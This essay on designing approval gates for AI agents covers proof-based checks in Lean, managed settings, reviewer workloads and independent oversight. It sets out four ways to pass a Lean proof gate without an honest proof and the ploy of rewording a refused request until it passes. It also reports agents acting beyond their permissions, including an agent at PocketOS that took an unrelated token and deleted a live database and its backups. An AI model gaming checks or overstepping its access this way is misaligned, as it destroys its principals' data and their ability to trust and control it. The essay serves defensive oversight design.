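Anyone who controls the statement to be proved, or the assumptions the proof may use, can waive a gate that requires a proof. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, has a core program called the kernel that checks every step. No manager can pressure the kernel, but it checks only whether the proof supports its statement.

Suppose an AI agent wants to transfer $500 from an account that holds $300, and the gate requires a proof that the transfer does not exceed the balance. No honest proof exists, because 500 ≤ 300 is false. All four of these submissions would still pass a gate that checked only whether Lean had accepted the file.

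| Submission | Method | What Lean lists as axioms |
|---|---|---|
| `theorem ok : 500 ≤ 300 := by sorry` | Leave the proof unfinished | `sorryAx` |
| `axiom exempt : 500 ≤ 300` followed by `theorem ok : 500 ≤ 300 := exempt` | Add an assumption | `exempt` |
| `theorem ok (h : 500 ≤ 300) : 500 ≤ 300 := h` | Put the assumption in the statement | Nothing |
| `theorem ok : 500 ≤ 300 + 1000 := by decide` | Change the specification | Nothing |

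Lean programmers write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. The word invokes an axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof) that "can be used to prove anything," according to Lean's documentation. Anyone can ask Lean to print the axioms a theorem relies on, so the first two submissions resemble a recorded waiver, provided somebody reads the record.

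The last two leave no such record. The third proves only that if the transfer is within the balance, then it is within the balance. In an example on Lean Zulip (2022), a forum for Lean users, someone used the same method to assume that 1 = 2 and prove that 3 = 4, and the report listed no axioms. The fourth is a correct proof about a customer with a $1,000 credit line, but nobody gave this customer one. Only someone who knows what the statement was supposed to be would notice.

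Other proof tools have the same weakness. Verus, which checks Rust programs, can report "0 errors" for a proof that merely assumes the program is correct, as *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains.

The remedy is to keep whoever supplies the proof from controlling the theorem statement. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a trusted party write the statement and then use a tool called comparator to check that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Jason Rute had argued on Lean Zulip in 2025 that one party should write the theorem and an untrusted agent should supply the proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes an AI proving system whose developers froze the statements and allowed only listed axioms, since an agent that can edit the file might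 weaken the theorem.

The gate must also build the statement from the real action. In the bank example, it should read the amount and the balance from the bank's own records instead of accepting the agent's description of the transfer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports a solver that ignored some of the commands in its input and then produced a valid proof about a different problem. The FAA depended on Boeing's description of MCAS, and reviewed the system less strictly because that description made it seem milder.

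Some assumptions are legitimate and unavoidable. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) formalizes in Lean a result from theoretical physics that has no rigorous proof within reach, by declaring the physics as axioms. A gate for an industrial plant would similarly have to assume that a valve closes within two seconds. Banning added axioms would make many gates useless. Instead, the gate's owner should keep the list of permitted axioms, with a reason and a review date for each, and treat it as a list of waivers.

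Philipp built something close to this. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of checkers. A person reviewed each specification, and the system then prevented the agents working from it from changing the approved text. Each checker came with a list of its remaining assumptions, and a tool rejected any proof shortcut missing from the list.

Agents could still object to a specification by reporting a conflict and giving evidence, but they could not edit the text to resolve it. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software projects and used a stricter form of objection. An agent could submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which a person then reviewed. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This is a kind of formal dissent for software, and it is easier to administer than NASA's because the kernel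 can check the proof.

A protected specification may still be wrong, and many harms are hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that "harm" has disputed borderline cases. They suggested starting with narrow rules, such as requiring that a DNA synthesizer provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proofs are also hard to produce for large programs. In August 2026 the best agent that Ye and colleagues tested fully solved only 27 of the 43 projects. For ordinary office work, a gate will therefore combine a few fixed rules, an AI reviewer that scores each output, and people who handle the doubtful cases.

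### What organizations did in 2025 and 2026

The makers of coding agents already let a customer's administrators set limits that individual developers cannot change. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these are called managed settings, and they override user and project settings. An administrator can forbid certain actions, switch off the mode that skips permission requests, and make the agent ignore developers' own permission rules. According to Anthropic's instructions, only an owner of the customer's account can grant access to the central console.

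OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes similar requirements for the company's coding agent, Codex. Administrators can set different requirements for different groups of employees and can require an automatic reviewer to rule on the agent's requests. OpenAI uses such controls on its own staff.

These products supply the specification and the means to enforce it, but the customer decides who controls the settings. A security department with its own budget can run the gate independently of the people responsible for the schedule. If the administrator is the engineering manager with the deadline, the settings restrict the developers, but the manager can still override the gate.

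Somebody also has to own the decision about what happens when a gate stops working. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's instructions, if Codex cannot fetch the centrally managed requirements and has no valid saved copy, it carries on without them, which engineers call failing open. This is a reasonable choice for a tool whose users could not otherwise work during a network fault, and the customer can also install requirements on each machine. But a gate on an action that nobody can undo should fail closed, meaning that the action waits until the gate is working again.

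Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, citing the Financial Times, attributes a December 2025 interruption at Amazon's cloud division to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes. But Gizmodo reported that Kiro was working with an engineer who had broader permissions than lower-ranking colleagues, and that the system treated it as an extension of that engineer, so it made the change without approval.

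Amazon disputes the newspaper's emphasis, saying that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that a misconfigured role caused it, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. This is a fair point about the cause, but Amazon and the newspaper agree on the important fact that the engineer's role had more power than it should have had. The extra permission worked as a standing waiver, so nobody had to grant one, and nobody was counting it.

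Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a "peer." A colleague on the same team with the same deadline could qualify, but would add little independence.

By March 2026 Amazon also required a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to Tessl, a company that sells AI development tools. As described, that rule would not have applied in December if the engineer with the broad permissions was senior, because it depends on the author's rank. Basing the level of review on what a change could damage would close this gap. In April, Steve Tarcza, an Amazon director, said of his team's work, "Nothing ships without someone looking at it and validating it." SoftwareSeni's *Amazon's Internal Probe*, which quotes him, also reports that Amazon wanted 80 percent of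 its developers to use AI, so the company was creating more work to review while promising to review all of it.

### A design for the whole gate

An organization that wanted to keep all six parts out of its delivery teams' control could set up a gate office. The office would report to someone with no delivery date to meet, such as a board committee, and get its money from headquarters. Its budget should rise automatically with the number of actions the gate handles, because a delivery team can double its number of agents in an afternoon and overwhelm reviewers on a fixed budget.

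Anyone could propose a change to the specification, the threshold or the list of assumptions, but only the gate office could make it. Before a change took effect, the office would run a sample of past actions through the new version and publish which previously blocked actions would now pass. This would expose a weakened rule even if its wording looked harmless.

Exceptions would need stronger approval as the possible harm increased, as waivers do in the American military's standard.

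| If the action goes wrong | Who may approve an exception | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The team can undo it within an hour, and nobody outside the team notices | One reviewer in the gate office | Up to a week, for identical actions |
| It harms customers or takes days to repair | A gate reviewer, plus someone from the department that would deal with the damage | This action only |
| It could injure people, or nobody can undo it | The same two, plus a senior official with no delivery date | This action only, after a waiting period |

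The gate office would choose the two approvers from different reporting lines, and each would judge the evidence separately. If they disagreed, the action would stay blocked while the requester appealed, and a deadline for the ruling would keep the office from prevailing simply because no one had ruled. Because delays don't hurt the office, its superiors should regularly test how many of its refusals were mistaken.

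Everyone inside the organization could read each exception, the reasons for it, and the names of its approvers. The public could read the specification, except for passages that would help an attacker, and see how many exceptions were granted at each level of harm and how many repeated an earlier one.

The last element is the approval key, a secret number that a computer uses to sign a message so that another computer can confirm who approved it. The database or payment system that carries out the action would accept only requests signed by the gate. The delivery team and its agents would have no copy of the key, so the protection would not depend on an agent following a rule.

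On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a car rental software company (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). The agent was working in what was supposed to be a separate test environment when it ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Thirty hours later, the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still restoring service. A signature requirement would have prevented the agent from using that token to delete the volume.

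Philipp's project had a related weakness. The verified checkers withstood the tests, but some ordinary tools that enforced the process did not. Even after repairs, these tools ran under the same computer account as the agents. He recommends moving that enforcement somewhere the agents cannot access.

A company as small as PocketOS may not have a second reporting line to hold a key. Its hosting provider could instead delay every deletion of a live database for two days, during which the customer could cancel it. A waiting period needs almost no staff, and it suits actions that are irreversible but rarely urgent.

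If the gate wrongly blocks a repair during an outage, the engineer on duty needs a way to bypass it. A sealed emergency key could open the gate for one hour, alert the gate office at once and guarantee a review the next day. Frequent use of this key would be a sign that the specification is wrong or that somebody is using emergencies to avoid review.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an organization's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the gate blocks 1 percent of them. If a person needs 10 minutes to review each blocked action, the reviews take about 17 hours a day (100 × 10 = 1,000 minutes). If the gate blocks 5 percent, they take about 83 hours.

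| | 1 percent blocked | 5 percent blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions a day | 100 | 500 |
| Hours of review | 17 | 83 |
| Reviewers needed, at six hours of review each | 3 | 14 |
| Reviewers needed if every action takes two | 6 | 28 |

If an organization hires three reviewers and then finds that its gate blocks 5 percent, the reviewers have about two minutes for each case. They will either let a queue build up, which angers the delivery teams, or start approving requests without reading them. The MIT modelers predicted something similar for overloaded safety staff at NASA.

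A high block rate also makes the reviews less useful. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful and the checker catches nine of them. If it blocks 1 percent of all actions, about one in 11 of the cases a reviewer sees is harmful. If it blocks 5 percent, about one in 56 is, and a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98 percent of the time.

If agents work around the clock and reviewers work one eight-hour shift a day, two-thirds of the blocked actions arrive when no reviewer is on duty, and these wait eight hours on average for review.

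The easiest way to cut the review load is usually to fix the rules that cause the most mistaken blocks. Some actions have a safer version that needs no review, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. Assigning a second reviewer only to the cases that need one also helps. If 80 of the 100 daily cases need one reviewer and 20 need two, the reviews take 20 hours instead of the 33 they would take with two reviewers for every case. The gate office should make these changes, because a delivery team would be tempted to raise the threshold instead, which would cut the load even faster.

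### When an AI agent makes the request

Older safety gates assumed that one person would ask to do something and another could refuse. When an AI agent takes the first person's place, one difference is speed. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A 10-minute review takes more than 60 times as long. People therefore cannot supervise agents by watching them and stepping in. They have to decide in advance which actions may proceed and make all others wait for review.

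Agents can also repeat a request with almost no effort. If a reviewer approves 2 percent of bad requests, an agent that submits the same bad request in 35 different wordings has a better than even chance of getting it through. The gate should therefore record each refusal against the requested action, so that a reworded request goes to the same reviewer along with the earlier versions.

Nobody can discipline an agent or protect it from a vindictive boss, but its training puts pressure on it. If its developers reward it for finishing tasks, the reward works much like the restricted stock that Boeing gave the MAX's chief project engineer for keeping to the schedule. Philipp could not tell from his data whether his agents' faulty work came from honest error or from attempts to pass the checks, and he designed the system to withstand both. Designing a gate this way is sensible because it avoids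 arguments about what an agent intended.

Responsibility has to stay with people, so a named person should accept the risk of each exception. The employee who started an agent should not count as the second approver of its request, because the two are in effect one requester. The Kiro incident suggests that an agent should also have its own identity, with narrower permissions than the person using it.

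With 10,000 actions a day, some automatic review is hard to avoid, so the reviewer may also be an AI system. An AI reviewer works in seconds and does not get bored. But if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may have learned the same wrong beliefs, so both could fail for the same reason. Almost all of Philipp's agents ran on one model, in separate sessions and without seeing one another's output. He warns that this separation does not make their errors independent, and suggests using a different family of models for one member of each pair. Models from different companies may still share much of their training data, so an organization would have to plant errors to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap.

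Checking with a different method gives more independence than checking with a different model. Philipp had agents write two checkers for most kinds of proof and verified them with two tools that rest on different foundations, so a mistake would have to get past both. The maintainers of Tau Ceti, a mathematical library that AI agents write in Lean, use AI reviewers for all proposed additions. People write the reviewers' rubric, and nothing enters the library until it passes a separate check of the axioms. The AI reviewers can therefore share a blind spot about style or usefulness without letting in an invalid proof. A gate for payments or medical records has no proof kernel to check most of its decisions, so people need to check more samples of its AI reviewers' work.

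### Could an outsider own the gate?

A gate office inside the company still depends on the company's leaders, who can replace its head or cut its budget. Outside ownership would remove that dependence. Dalrymple and colleagues thought that the acceptable level of risk should ideally be set through collective deliberation, which also suggests that no single company should set it.

An outsider can control part of the gate without running it. Where the gate relies on proofs, the outsider can write the specification, hold the comparison copy and recheck the proofs. Rechecking the proofs for the 3,726 logical queries in Philipp's main test took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the original verification. As Ammann notes, a regulator that accepts a vendor's proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use, and the vendor may need to prove this without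 revealing its secrets. Both problems still need research.

Independent assessors, such as those now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, have the technical skill to test the checker and audit a sample of exceptions. They could also hold one of the two keys for the most dangerous actions. But Gujarat's pollution audits showed the danger of letting a company choose and pay its own assessor.

An insurer that covers damage by a company's AI agents has money at stake, because it bears part of *L*, the loss. It can demand a gate, read the log and charge more when exceptions accumulate. But it pays only up to the policy's limit. If an accident would cost 1,000 and the limit is 100, the insurer pays only a tenth of the loss. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that demands a strict gate may lose them. They are better suited to guarding against frequent, moderate losses, such as deleted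 databases, than against rare catastrophes.

Public bodies can bind every company at once and do not have to please customers. But they are too slow to rule on individual actions, and the recent history of the NRC shows that a government can press its own regulator to move faster. A public body would be best suited to the parts of the gate that change slowly. It could write the specification for a short list of extreme harms, set the threshold, require companies to keep a log they cannot alter, and approve any change to these parts. The company's gate office would handle everything else.

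### Rivals without a gate

The main practical objection is that a company with a gate will lose to competitors without one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that a technical solution does not keep people safe if some developers do not adopt it.

How much a gate slows a company depends mostly on how often it blocks good work. If an organization runs 10,000 agent actions a day and the gate blocks 1 percent of them, three reviewers can handle the blocked actions, which is a small burden. At 5 percent the company needs 14 reviewers, and the objection becomes more serious. A rival could copy everything except the exceptions for severe harms, which are the slowest part, but it would gain speed mostly in the cases where speed is most dangerous.

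The objection is weaker once a company's own losses are counted. PocketOS lost more than a day of service because of an action that a waiting period would have stopped, and a competitor with faster agents and no gate faces the same risk. Ammann argues that guarantees would also let organizations use AI in work where they now hesitate, such as balancing an electricity grid or designing clinical trials. A company selling to these organizations might win business because of its gate.

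The objection is much stronger when the harm falls on outsiders, because competition will then push a company to loosen the threshold a little at a time. Telling the company that gates are cheap will not help for long. Its rivals need to face the same rule, either by law or because insurers and large customers all demand it. The rule has to cover the threshold and the exceptions as well as require a gate.
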